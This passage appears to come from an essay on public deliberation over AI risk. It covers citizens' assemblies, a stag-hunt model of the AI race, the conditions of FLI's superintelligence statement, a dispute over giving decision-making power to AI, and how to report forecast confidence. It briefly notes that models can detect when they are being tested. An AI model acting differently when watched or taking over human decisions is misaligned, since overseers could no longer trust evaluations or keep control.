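*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. Assemblies would decide which risks a society will accept, help set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, which call for speed and sometimes secrecy.

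*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, after a three-month briefing, choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts, and a government centre would test how models trained on each one behave. But AI companies would supply some of the candidate constitutions, and experts from government and industry would write the briefing materials, so both groups could influence the council's choice.

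The most ambitious proposal is for a global assembly to set the pace of AI development. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, make it in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each of two countries, racing is worth 1, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each country should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. Landemore and Tang think inspections and a witness trusted by both sides could give each country that confidence.

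The argument works only if the race is a stag hunt, meaning that both governments would rather slow down together than win. A government that thought the danger was tiny might prefer a lead over its rival to a joint slowdown, and would then race even if it were sure the rival would stop. Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends partly on p(doom), which an assembly can't settle. Governments would also have to respect the assembly's decisions. If it drew 1,000 people from around the world in proportion to population, only about 40 would be American, and the US government would be unlikely to let the other 960 decide.

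### Two conditions for building superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the letter would lift the ban only with broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably, and with strong public buy-in.

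The first condition is only partly a question for experts, because "safely" involves a value judgment. Researchers could agree that the risk of extinction was 0.5% and still disagree about whether that was safe. Suppose the condition required nine in ten AI researchers to put the risk at 1% or less. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, about a quarter did. It is hard to say what evidence would convince the others while models can detect when they are being tested and nobody has observed a superintelligence. Whether the condition was met would also depend on who counted as a researcher.

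Some people worry that a consensus may never form. Supporters of the ban can reply that a consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, and that climate scientists reached one despite persistent dissent. But climate scientists had more than a century of temperature records. Supporters should also worry that researchers might agree superintelligence is safe and be wrong.

The second condition doesn't specify which public must agree or how strongly. American support doesn't look strong at present, since 64% of Americans say AI is already developing too fast. If the condition meant 60% support in a poll, the wording of the question might decide the result. A referendum would at least make people vote on a specific proposal. In 1978 Austria held one on whether to open the completed Zwentendorf nuclear power station. Just over 50% voted against, and it never opened. But a superintelligence built in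 California could endanger everybody, and even unanimous support from Americans, who are about 4% of humanity, would not amount to consent from the rest. Requiring a majority in every country would let any country veto the project.

The two conditions also depend on each other. People can't give informed support unless someone can tell them roughly how large the risk is, and scientists can't call superintelligent AI safe until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. As one solution, parliaments or assemblies could first set a limit, then ask scientists whether the evidence shows that the risk is below it. Scientists couldn't show this for any strict limit today. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that requiring such evidence puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

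### Handing decisions to AI

If people built a safe superintelligence, they would still have to decide how much power to give it. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued publicly for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

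According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

People could test whether an AI makes better decisions than a doctor or a minister, starting with small decisions, because that is a factual question. Whether people should keep the final say even when more people would die as a result is a question of value, and running an AI company gives nobody special authority to answer it. The Swiss assembly summed up its answer as "AI, good servant, bad master". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a US poll in which 62% saw a high risk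 of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but delegating many tasks to AI can amount to letting it govern. If a city lets AI decide who gets housing, which restaurants to inspect and which roads to repair, its elected council may have little left to decide. The council's ability to take those decisions back would then matter a great deal, and it would depend on whether people still had the skills and legal power to make them.

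### Stating a forecast clearly

A percentage alone gives the public little to deliberate about. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, officials' estimates of the chance that he was in the house ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who studied the case, distinguish a probability from the confidence behind it. They divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far the estimate might shift in response to new information. For example, you might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to one boxer beating another when you have heard of neither. Nothing you could easily learn would change the first estimate, but checking the boxers' records could change the second to 80%.

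AI Impacts could report its best-known result in this way:

| Element | December 2024 survey of AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Date | None |
| Median | 10% |
| Range of opinion | A quarter said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more |
| Basis | Personal judgment, without a base rate or a tested model |
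| Reliability | Low, because nobody can check such answers and about 90% of those invited didn't reply |
| Response to new information | Unknown, because the survey didn't ask what would change people's minds |

The last row matters most to a government considering a delay to learn more. For a government that must act at once, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts can always reduce a range of probabilities to a single best estimate.

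The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also separates probability from confidence. It rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. It generally adds a likelihood, such as "very likely" for 90–100%, only when its confidence is high. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers interpreted these phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and understood them better when the numbers appeared beside the words.

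The IPCC's 2021 report shows how to include a danger that scientists can't yet quantify well. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added that scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough to rule out a rise approaching two metres, a projection it marked as low confidence. An assessment of AI could similarly give probabilities for capabilities over the next year or two and discuss extinction separately, with low confidence. It would also have to explain why extinction from AI deserves more attention than the many far-fetched disasters that scientists can't rule out either.
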